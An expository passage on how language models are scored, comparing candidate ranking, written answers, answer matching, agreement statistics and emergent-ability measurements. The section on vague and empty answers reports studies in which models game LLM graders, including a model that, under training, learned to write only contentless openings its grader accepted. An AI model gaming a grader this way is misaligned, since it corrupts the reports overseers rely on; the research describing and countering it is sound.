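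On another dataset, TANGO, the correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The sentences ranked there came from the models' own continuations, so the models were likely to write them. Subramonian and colleagues conclude that the models were unlikely to produce the prewritten sentences in MISGENDERED, so rankings of those sentences are a poor guide to what the models write.

Two members of the team also read 2,400 continuations. The models often avoided pronouns by repeating a name or occupation, and sometimes added gendered words such as "girl" with no basis in the text. Ranking four pronouns cannot detect either behaviour, because it compares only those pronouns.

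### Why sampling makes disagreement unavoidable

Even a perfectly measured ranking can disagree with what a model writes. Ranking always returns the best-scoring candidate, while sampling also produces the others some of the time. In a simplified calculation, Subramonian and colleagues assume that each pronoun is one token and that the next word the model writes is one of the candidate pronouns. The lowest possible probability of disagreement is then

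1 − (probability of the most likely candidate) / (total probability of all candidates)

The same reasoning applies to short answers. In the earlier Australian example, the three candidates had probabilities of about 0.20 for "Sydney", 0.14 for "Canberra" and 0.015 for "Alice Springs, Northern Territory". Ranking by total log-probability always selects "Sydney". Among sampled replies that begin with one of the three, only about 57% begin with "Sydney", so ranking and sampling choose different answers in the other 43%. Their marks differ less often, because "Sydney" and "Alice Springs" are both wrong.

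When a sentence continues after the blank, disagreement can be higher than this minimum. Suppose a model gives "they" a probability of 0.5 and "she" 0.4, but the rest of the sentence has a probability of 0.1 after "they" and 0.2 after "she". The products are 0.05 and 0.08, so ranking the complete sentences selects "she". A model writing from left to right fills the blank before it generates the rest of the sentence, so it is more likely to write "they" than "she".

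Under greedy decoding, the formula's minimum falls to zero because the model always writes the most probable next token. Disagreement can still occur because the rest of the sentence can change the ranking, as in this example, or because the model may write something outside the list.

### Base models, small models and everyday use

Biderman and colleagues see ranking as most useful for base models and small models, which may have relevant knowledge but cannot reliably write a usable answer. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy with cloze scoring and 26.5% with letters, an even wider gap than on the harder ARC questions. They attribute its near-random lettered results to a failure to follow the task and output format. They argue that if lettered scoring had been the standard, researchers might have concluded that the model's training data was worthless and spent a lot of time looking for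 a nonexistent fault.

Solved examples also tend to help less under ranking, because the model does not need to learn how to phrase a reply. With 64 examples in the prompt, Gopher gained 0.2 points on HellaSwag, 1.0 on PIQA, 3.5 on WinoGrande and 7.3 on Social IQa. The same number of examples raised InstructGPT's EM on NQ-Open by 21.3 points. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is rough.

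Ranking needs no program to extract an answer from a reply. Raimondi and colleagues point out that a rigid extraction rule may reject "The correct answer is (c)" even when (c) is right. They also value ranking because it gives the same result each time, whereas sampled replies vary. However, greedy decoding also removes most of that variation, and ranking results depend on the settings used. Hoffmann and colleagues found that choices such as the scoring rule and prompt format could change accuracy by up to 19 points.

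Ranking also takes less computation. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), which compares written and probability-based versions of the same tests, explains that a model can score a complete candidate in one step but has to generate text one token at a time. Ranking four candidates takes four steps, while writing a 200-token reply takes 200.

Ranking also produces probabilities that can reveal small improvements. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* notes that accuracy does not change until the correct answer becomes more probable than every other candidate, even if its probability has been rising. Biderman and colleagues suggest the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, as a smoother alternative.

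The main argument for generation is that it is closer to how people use these models. Someone who asks a chatbot about Australia's capital provides no options and reads whatever it writes. Generation can therefore reveal a false explanation, an evasive reply or an answer the evaluator did not expect. But the replies are harder to grade. An extraction rule written for one model's style may fail on another's, so a low score can reflect formatting as well as wrong answers. Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the extraction code and the replies so that others can tell the two apart.

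Subramonian and colleagues advise choosing the method that matches how the model will be used. A speech-recognition system may use a language model to choose among possible transcripts, and ranking tests that task directly. For a chatbot, they recommend testing what it writes.

### Reasoning and hidden probabilities

Ranking is poorly suited to models that reason before they answer. One question from Raimondi and colleagues asks for the gradient of a function of three variables at a given point. A person would work out three derivatives and then write (1, −1, 0). Ranking evaluates that answer directly after the question, with no working in between. A low score may therefore mean only that the model could not solve the problem in one step.

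In principle, an evaluator could account for the reasoning by averaging over everything the model might write first. If r stands for one possible piece of reasoning, the probability of answer y to question x is

P(y | x) = sum over all r of P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

There are far too many possible reasoning texts to sum over their probabilities. The evaluator can instead sample some reasoning and rank the candidates given that reasoning, but this gives up most of the savings in computation. The reasoning may also end with "so the gradient is (1, −1, 0)", in which case the ranking mostly repeats a conclusion the model has already written.

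Ranking is also impossible for the many commercial models whose interfaces don't provide the probabilities. Some provide limited access, which may be enough to compare answer letters but not to score full answers. Biderman and colleagues point out that outsiders may have to trust the developer's own figures for tests that need probabilities.

### Two measurements in one table

Raimondi and colleagues faced this problem with their mathematics questions, so they used ranking for the open models only. The closed models received all three options and had to reply with 0, 1 or 2 inside a tag. A reply in the wrong format counted as an error.

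One table labels all the results "normalized accuracy", although only the ranked scores involve length normalisation. The table below gives some of these results, each with its scoring method.

| Model | Method | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written choice | 90.9 |
| GPT-5 | Written choice | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Ranking | 89.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Ranking | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Written choice | 86.5 |
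| Llama-3.1 8B | Ranking | 70.4 |

Both groups had three options, so the chance correction uses the same 33% level for each and does not make their scores comparable. The closed models could compare the options and might have produced hidden reasoning before replying, but they could also lose points for formatting. Formatting errors could not lower the ranked models' scores, which depended on the probability each model assigned to the exact wording of each answer.

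These differences could favour either group, and the size of their effect is unknown because no model was scored by both methods. The table therefore can't show whether Qwen3-Coder is better at these questions than Gemini 3 Flash. Comparisons within each group are safer. Testing the open models with the closed models' prompt as well would have allowed all eight to be compared on the same test and shown how much the scoring method mattered.

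## How the scores compare with human and verified judgement

A scoring method can get a model's average right and still score many of its answers wrongly. Suppose people accept 60 of a model's 100 answers, and a scoring program also accepts 60. The program may still have rejected 30 correct answers and accepted 30 wrong ones. To detect such errors, a researcher has to compare the program's result for each answer with a trusted judgement, either from people or from a reliable checking program.

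### Scott's pi

The simplest comparison is the share of answers on which the two verdicts agree, but this can look high for a useless grader. If people accept 95 of 100 answers, a grader that accepts everything agrees with them 95% of the time. Scott's pi corrects for this:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If m is the average of the two graders' acceptance rates, then

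Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)²

The table applies the formula to four invented cases with 100 answers each.

| People accept | Grader accepts | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | π |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 50 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 70 | 70 | 90% | 58% | 0.76 |
| 95 | 95 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| 70 | 100 | 70% | 74.5% | −0.18 |

In the third case, the people and the grader each reject five answers but never the same one, so their 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance. In the last case, the grader accepts every answer, so Cohen's kappa, a better-known measure, would be exactly 0. Chandak and colleagues prefer Scott's pi because, at a fixed level of agreement, kappa rises as the difference between the two acceptance rates grows.

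### Written answers in mathematics

Chandak and colleagues made their first comparison on Level 5 of MATH, the hardest level in a set of competition problems. These problems also exist in a multiple-choice version. The model Qwen2.5-7B wrote free-form answers, which were checked with MATH-Verify, a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. The researchers treated its results as the trusted verdicts and compared them with the results of other methods.

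| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---:|
| Cloze ranking | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
| Each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

In answer matching, a language model checks whether a written answer means the same as the reference. A 1.7-billion-parameter matcher agreed with MATH-Verify far better than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 did when it graded answers without the reference.

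To pass the third test, Qwen2.5-7B had to call the correct option true and every other option false. It passed on about 50% of the questions, close to the 52% of its written answers that answer matching marked correct, but π was only 0.43. Ordinary multiple choice scored the model too high. In 85% of the cases where it disagreed with MATH-Verify, the model had picked the right option but written a wrong answer.

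The first three methods don't use the written answer, so their π measures how well success in one format predicts success in another. It could not realistically reach 1, because even a second written attempt by the same model would sometimes get a different verdict. But 0.07 is still very low. If two methods each passed half the questions, a π of 0.07 would mean they agreed on 53.5% of them, compared with 50% by chance.

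### How far the cloze result reaches

Mathematics is an unusually hard case for cloze ranking because the model can't work through a problem first, which Chandak and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the poor agreement. This should matter much less for factual questions that need only recall, such as naming Australia's capital. The result also comes from one model and one scoring rule, and other rules can change cloze accuracy by 20 points or more. It therefore doesn't settle how well ranking predicts written answers to factual questions.

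*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) collected nine models' answers to 400 TriviaQA questions, with five solved examples in each prompt. It then compared human verdicts on those answers with the verdicts of eleven language models and two string-matching rules. The table shows some of the results. The exact-match figure was calculated from its reported difference from the human figure.

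| Grader | Scott's π with human verdicts |
|---|---:|
| Individual people, against the majority | 0.96 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 |
| Containment | 0.64 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.59 |
| Exact match | about 0.32 |

Llama-3 8B agreed with human graders on more than 80% of answers, but its agreement was less impressive after correcting for chance. Graders with over 90% agreement could still give a model a score more than 10 points away from the human one. When π, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was above 0.80, the difference was at most 5 points.

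Containment ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, although it misjudged many individual answers. This supports the argument that a crude rule can rank systems well if its errors are consistent. The solved examples probably helped, because they encouraged all nine models to answer in the same short form.

No comparable π seems to exist for cloze ranking on factual questions, but the figures Lyu and colleagues reported for LLaMA-2-7B on MMLU give a rough upper limit. The model was right on 41.6% of the questions by ranking and 32.6% in writing, and the two methods chose the same option on 26.5%. Even if every shared choice was correct, the two methods agreed on whether the model was right on at most 78.8% of the questions. Chance agreement at those accuracies is 53.3%, so π was at most 0.55 and may have been far lower. LLaMA-2-7B is an old base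 model, and its written replies also chose from a list, so this limit is weak evidence about current models answering without options.

*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) reports a closer experiment. For the same questions, it compares hand-graded free-form continuations of up to 50 tokens with four methods that score the given answers, including string probabilities and the probabilities of option labels. The choice of method changes the predictions. The paper does not give a value of π for factual recall.

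### Human verdicts on exam questions

Chandak and colleagues also tested answers in ordinary language. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 exam questions with up to ten options each, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is correct?"), so they had DeepSeek-V3 rate how well each MMLU-Pro question would work alone and kept about 5,500. They drew 800 of these from across the subjects and split them among four models, 200 each. All four answered every GPQA-Diamond question.

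Two members of the team compared the answers with the references, using web searches and calculators. They also marked whether each question was specific enough to stand alone and had only one correct answer. The team kept only the questions that both people said met these conditions, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. This removed many questions in law, psychology and history, so the results apply mostly to subjects with definite answers.

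On both sets, the methods ranked much as they had in mathematics. As matchers, recent DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Models judging without a reference did worse, mainly because they accepted wrong answers, and multiple choice did worse still. Answer matching had only recently become this good. Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in July 2023, did about as well as multiple choice or slightly better when used as a matcher.

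People and the matcher models used the same reference answers, so their agreement shows that the models can compare answers as people do. An error in a reference answer would distort both sets of judgements.

Changing the method also changed the ranking of the 17 models. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up under answer matching, while R1-Distill Llama 70B fell on MMLU-Pro and WizardLM 2 fell on GPQA-Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that rose had been optimised for chat, and that some of those that fell had been judged mainly by multiple-choice tests.

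Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, because models wrote shorter responses without options, which saved enough to cover the cost of the matcher. When given options, a model typically first solved the problem as if there were none. If its answer was not listed, it tried again or went through the options one by one.

### Finding the answer from the options alone

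Multiple-choice scores overstate what models know partly because the options can give the answer away. In one MMLU-Pro question about the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands, nine options end in "J/K" and the correct one is just "0". A model could pick it as the odd one out without knowing any physics.

Chandak and colleagues measured how common such clues are by training Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then testing it on held-out questions.

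| Test set | Chance, % | Accuracy without the question, % |
|---|---:|---:|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |

GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag meant to reduce such problems. MMLU-Pro was built from MMLU with extra distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the margin over chance grew from 14 points to 31. Model-written distractors may therefore be easier to tell apart from correct answers than human-written ones.

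These figures show how much information the options contain, but an ordinary model may not use all of it. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Cloze ranking hides the options from the model, but this doesn't fully remove the problem, as the answer-only scores on PIQA and HellaSwag showed.

### How answer matching works

The evaluator first gives the tested model the question alone and collects its reply, or only the final answer if the model reasons at length. The matcher then receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer.

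Chandak and colleagues prompt the matcher to judge only whether the answer matches the reference, not whether it is correct. The answer must contain at least as much information as the reference, so "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but "dog" does not match the reference "Labrador". A numerical answer must differ from the reference by less than 1% of the average of the two values. The matcher ends its reply with 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch, which a program then reads.

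The matcher should accept "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and reject "It is not Canberra but Sydney". Neither token F1 nor containment could score both answers correctly. Matching is also easier than judging without a reference, because the reference supplies Australia's capital.

### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

Grading answers only as right or wrong treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with three grades. An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference without contradicting it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even tentatively, and not attempted if it neither fully contains the reference nor contradicts it.

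For the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst". "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because the extra name contradicts the reference, so listing several guesses does not help.

The team read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the ChatGPT-based grader on two. The grader did worse in a separate check, in which a third person answered 1,000 of the questions. It marked 56 of these answers wrong, but on inspection 15 of the 56 were right. These mistakes affected 1.5% of all the answers in the check and over a quarter of the grader's rejections.

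SimpleQA combines the grades into an F-score, which is unrelated to token F1 although it is also a harmonic mean. It averages the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If C is the share correct and A the share attempted, the score simplifies to

F = 2C / (1 + A)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%. Their F-scores were closer, at 35.0 and 38.4, because Claude left 35% of the questions unattempted. The F-score still rewards guessing, because an extra guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, or about 19% for GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers as an alternative.

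In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised the questions and the grading. To find unclear grading rules, they had the original grader mark each answer ten times at a high temperature, then read the answers on which its verdicts varied most. The verdicts often varied because an answer included additional information, gave an approximate number or was evasive.

The new references include an acceptable range for numerical answers. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the reference is 8,282, and the original grader rejected 8,333. The new range, 8,199 to 8,365, includes it. Adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Under the revised prompt, the grader also accepts an answer that mentions several candidates only if it eventually commits to the right one, and marks it as not attempted if it never commits.

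Evaluations treat extra claims differently. Haas and colleagues tell the grader to ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference. The prompt in *Cortex* (2026) uses the same three grades for SimpleQA but counts an answer as incorrect if it "adds a false claim". "Canberra, founded in 1813" would therefore pass under the first prompt but fail under the second if the grader detects that the date is wrong. The same replies could therefore get different SimpleQA scores.

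### PEDANTS, a cheaper matcher

Calling a large model to judge every answer can be slow and expensive, especially during training, when the same questions come up many times. In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) built a small classifier to judge answers instead. They adapted its rules from quiz contests, where judges have long had to decide which variants of an answer to accept.

PEDANTS first predicts the type of question, such as "who" or "when", and which of seven rules applies. One rule accepts well-known alternative names, and another requires exact dates. A second classifier combines these predictions with the words themselves, token F1, precision and recall to judge whether the answer is correct. Both stages use logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features. The training data came partly from GPT-4 and partly from the 9,090 examples used for BEM.

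PEDANTS uses the question type to distinguish between answers with equal F1 scores. "Joseph Biden" has an F1 of 0.5 against "Joe Biden", and so does "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021". The PEDANTS rules accept "Joseph Biden" but reject "2021" because the question asked when Biden became president and the reference gives a full date.

| Method | Minutes per 10,000 answers | Disk space | Fee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
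| Exact match | 0.05 | none | none |
| PEDANTS | 1 | 5 MB | none |
| GPT-4 | 140 | unknown | $120 |

Across datasets with different answer styles, PEDANTS agreed with people more consistently than exact match did. It ranked all the tested models correctly on four of six datasets. GPT-4 was the most reliable grader overall, although it sometimes accepted "2018" when the reference was "March 25, 2018".

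PEDANTS captures little of what words mean. If "chilly" is missing from its vocabulary, it can't connect the word with "cold" and compares the strings instead. The GPT-4 prices date from 2024, and good results from small open models have since weakened the argument that PEDANTS saves money. It still needs no graphics processor, which makes it suitable for repeated checks of short answers, but it is less suited to long explanations.

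### Vague and empty answers

A model might exploit the matcher by giving vague answers or naming several. Kamalloo and colleagues found in 2023 that InstructGPT accepted many long answers with unsupported details. On TriviaQA, Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that gave just part of the required answer. Llama-3 70B rejected 23.3% of these incomplete answers.

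Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested three strategies on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond: padding the answer, giving vague or multiple answers when unsure, and stating the correct answer first but contradicting it later. Two models wrote the answers, and four other setups, using models from GPT-4.1 mini down to Gemma-2-2B, acted as matchers. The study reports that the strategies lowered average scores, except with the Gemma matcher on GPQA-Diamond.

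The paper's own effect sizes are less uniform. When Qwen2.5-7B hedged on GPQA-Diamond and the matchers could give partial credit, seven of the eight effects were slightly positive. Hedging had less effect on yes-or-no verdicts. It turned a failure into a pass on at most 9.4% of the questions, but raised the partial-credit score on 13% to 49%. The results also depended on the matcher, since Gemma sometimes passed every answer in a group. The strategies used fixed prompts, so the results don't show what would happen if a model learned from the matcher's verdicts.

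*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an unintended result from training a model with a Qwen2.5-72B grader. The model stopped solving problems and wrote only generic opening phrases, which the grader had been accepting as correct even though it was given the reference answers.

The team then gave several graders ten responses with no content, such as punctuation marks and opening phrases. On questions from many subjects, Llama-3 70B accepted 66.2% of them on average and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 51.4%. The rate was 10.4% for GPT-4o, 0.9% for o1 and 0.7% for Claude 4. Larger graders often accepted more of these responses. Asking the grader to reason first, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help.

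Zhao and colleagues retrained graders on 160,000 ordinary grading examples and 20,000 contentless openings labelled as wrong. The resulting graders accepted almost none of the empty responses, and the smaller one still agreed closely with people on normal answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90. Leaving the question out of the grading prompt also made graders substantially less likely to accept empty responses, but a matcher sometimes needs the question to decide whether two answers are equivalent. In an ordinary evaluation, a simple program could reject blank or punctuation-only replies before they reach the matcher.

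### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

A grader that matches answers to a reference should follow the reference even when it conflicts with the grader's own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that graders often scored by their own knowledge instead. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with that knowledge, so misunderstanding the task was not the cause. *Task Matters* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT-4o on 50 hand-checked examples. GPT-5.2 showed the steepest decline in the paper's wider tests of conflicting information, so newer models may not solve the problem.

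If a dataset wrongly listed "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a grader that ignored the reference and relied on what it learned in training would happen to give the right verdict. But if a country moved its capital after the grader's training ended, the grader could reject a correct answer. Ignoring the reference also makes errors hard to trace, because the evaluator can't tell whether a verdict came from the reference or from the grader's training.

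Some reference answers contain errors. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have problems such as ambiguity or conflicting sources, even though two people had agreed on each answer. A difference of one or two points between good models can therefore come from faulty questions.

Answer matching also works poorly when a question has several different correct answers. Asked for an example of a US government monopoly, a model may correctly name the United States Postal Service, but a matcher that follows its instructions will reject that answer if the dataset lists only other monopolies. Dataset writers can list all the acceptable answers or make the question narrower, as SimpleQA's writers did when they had to ask "which city" instead of "where". Chandak and colleagues dropped unsuitable questions, including those with several distinct answers, so their high agreement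 figures do not cover such questions.

### Getting the same verdict twice

Companies update and withdraw the models they host, so the original grader may be unavailable when someone repeats an evaluation. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, and running it at temperature 0 removes most random variation. Chandak and colleagues graded the same answers with DeepSeek-V3, Llama-4 Scout and Qwen3-4B and found no statistically significant change in the ranking of the tested models. Neither they nor Ho and colleagues, who used reading-comprehension questions, found signs that graders favoured their own answers.

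Newer commercial graders also agree closely with one another on short factual answers. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same verdict on 805 of 850 free-form answers (94.7%). They could still make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with human verdicts.

Model graders differ in how closely they agree with people, so the choice of grader still needs checking. In tests by Ho and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 72B's verdicts had an average correlation of 0.85 with human labels, compared with 0.65 for Mistral 7B. Job titles were harder to grade than numbers. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 model graders with people on 1,994 items. Thirty-six graders had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also reached the study's top tier for agreement on individual items.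 The people sometimes disagreed with one another (their average Cohen's kappa was 0.80), so no grader could be expected to match them all perfectly.

Candidate ranking needs no grader, and Raimondi and colleagues value its repeatability. But the π of 0.07 in mathematics shows that a repeatable method can still be a poor measure of written answers. Evaluators who use answer matching can make their results easier to check by publishing the replies, references, grading prompt and exact grader version, along with human verdicts on a sample.

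## How the choice of score changes the picture of progress

Developers also use these scores to track a model through training and to compare models of different sizes. The same gradual improvement can look like a steady rise under one score and a sudden jump under another.

### Exact match as a product

Suppose a model gets each token of a reference answer right with probability p, and the reference has L tokens. If errors at different tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability

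p × p × … × p = pᴸ

With five tokens, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the expected exact match from 0.33 to 0.59. The table gives the expected exact match for other values.

| p | 1 token | 2 tokens | 5 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
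| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

When 20-token answers are scored by exact match, a model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 still fails almost every question, and most of the gain in its score comes after per-token accuracy passes 0.9. The expected number of wrong tokens, L × (1 − p) for answer length L and per-token accuracy p, falls at the same rate throughout.

The independence assumption is rarely true. After "Charles", the token "Darwin" is nearly certain, and some questions are easier than others. If p is 1 on half the questions and 0.6 on the rest, the average is 0.8, but exact match on five-token answers is 0.54 rather than the 0.33 the formula gives. So the formula explains the shape of the curve better than its height. The formula also matters less for factual recall than for arithmetic or code, because names and dates often have only a few tokens.

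### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from them. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

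In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of score had produced many of these jumps. Their explanation uses the formula above, and they acknowledge that its independence assumption is false. They tested models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped between model sizes. They rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, and found that the models improved smoothly with size.

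Small test sets made the jumps look sharper. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. With more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities on an earlier list of emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy is also all-or-nothing, so ranking candidates can produce jumps, just as matching text can. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the Brier score replaced multiple-choice accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that all emergent abilities are artefacts of the choice of score.

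### Replies to the 2023 paper

Berti and colleagues object that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has made a one-token error but is wrong by 7,000. They also point out that the paper's plot of the larger test's results uses a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gentle.

Some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, still showed jumps under scores that give partial credit. The translation evidence is weaker than it seems because it relies on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

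*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares test scores with pre-training loss, the average negative log-probability per token of the training text. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved smoothly as the loss fell. Scores on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, stayed at chance until the loss dropped below about 2.2. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold, although it is a continuous score. The Brier score improved earlier, but it was no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability.

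The test format may explain part of this delay. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes jumps on MMLU largely to models learning to answer in the required multiple-choice form. However, scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt format, rose smoothly in the 2024 study, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Another explanation, from Zhao and colleagues, is that training runs differ by chance. They reset the top of a small Qwen model to random values 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. Some copies stayed near 0% accuracy because they never learned the answer format, while the rest reached at least 25%, the chance level. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. So the probability that a run succeeds can grow smoothly with model size even when a curve drawn from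 single runs jumps.

Abrupt changes also occur inside models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes induction heads, components that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In one set of models, these formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the models' ability to learn from their prompts improved sharply over the same period. The choice of score therefore explains some sudden jumps, but probably not all of them.

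### Why ranking accuracy is hard to predict

Ranking accuracy depends on the probability the model gives to each distractor as well as to the correct answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* with a four-option question whose correct answer has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other 0.6 is split evenly, giving each distractor 0.2, but wrong if one distractor gets all of it.

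The next table uses invented probabilities to follow the question about Australia's capital through training.

| Stage of training | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Canberra's share of the two | Ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 56% | correct |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 40% | wrong |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 44% | wrong |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% | correct |

The probability of "Canberra" rises at every stage, but the model seems to get the answer right, then wrong, then right again. Early in training, it may be learning that the answer to such questions is an Australian city, which raises the probability of both candidates.

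Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely different scores followed the amount of computation used in training, question by question, for five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On the harder part of ARC, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation on about 90% of the questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Accuracy followed computation even less closely. The Brier score was barely better, because it also depends on the incorrect options.

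Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. A shift of probability between two incorrect options changes accuracy only if one of them is nearly as probable as the correct answer, so the shifts do not cancel out. To forecast accuracy, a developer would need to predict the probability of each incorrect option on each question. Correct and incorrect options usually become more probable together, but for a given probability of the correct answer, the total probability of the incorrect ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

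### The probability of the correct answer as a score

One alternative is to ignore the distractors and report the probability of the correct answer, averaged over the questions. In the table above, this score would rise from 0.05 to 0.30 without a dip. Qian and colleagues compared this score with accuracy in October 2026, as part of a wider study of how to evaluate base models during training. They considered a developer who trains small models on several collections of text and keeps the one that gives the best results.

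They tested 26 models of 2 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. The models had the same architecture and differed only in their training text. The study used 80 tasks and saved versions of each model, known as checkpoints, from 11 points in training. It varied eight choices, including the number of solved examples, the prompt format and the score, and judged each combination by three criteria:

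- Monotonicity is the rank correlation between a model's scores and its progress through training.
- Non-randomness is the best model's final margin over chance, divided by the typical variation in scores over the last five checkpoints.
- Ranking consistency is the average agreement between the rankings of the models at neighbouring checkpoints, measured by Kendall's tau.

The team compared two options, such as accuracy and answer probability, by pairing combinations that differed only in that choice and counting how often each option did better, with a tie counting as half a win for each. They repeated the main comparisons on three larger multilingual models: OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each option won, averaged over the three criteria.

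| Option | 2-billion-parameter models | Larger models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer probability | 93 | 63 |
| Accuracy | 6 | 37 |
| Cloze scoring | 76 | 61 |
| Lettered scoring | 20 | 38 |

Accuracy did better mostly because it became a steadier sign of progress. On monotonicity alone, its win rate rose from 9% to 53%, while answer probability's fell from 92% to 44%. Once a model performs well above chance, more of the correct answers are close to overtaking the leading distractor, so smaller improvements can raise accuracy. Qian and colleagues treat the differences between the two groups as suggestive because they had only three larger models. They also compared cloze and lettered scoring only in Finnish and Norwegian.

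At both model sizes, five solved examples did better than none, several prompt wordings did better than one, and dividing log-probabilities by the number of characters helped slightly. For the small models, the combination of the best option for each setting ranked sixth of the 264 available in all four languages.

### Two setups that reverse a ranking

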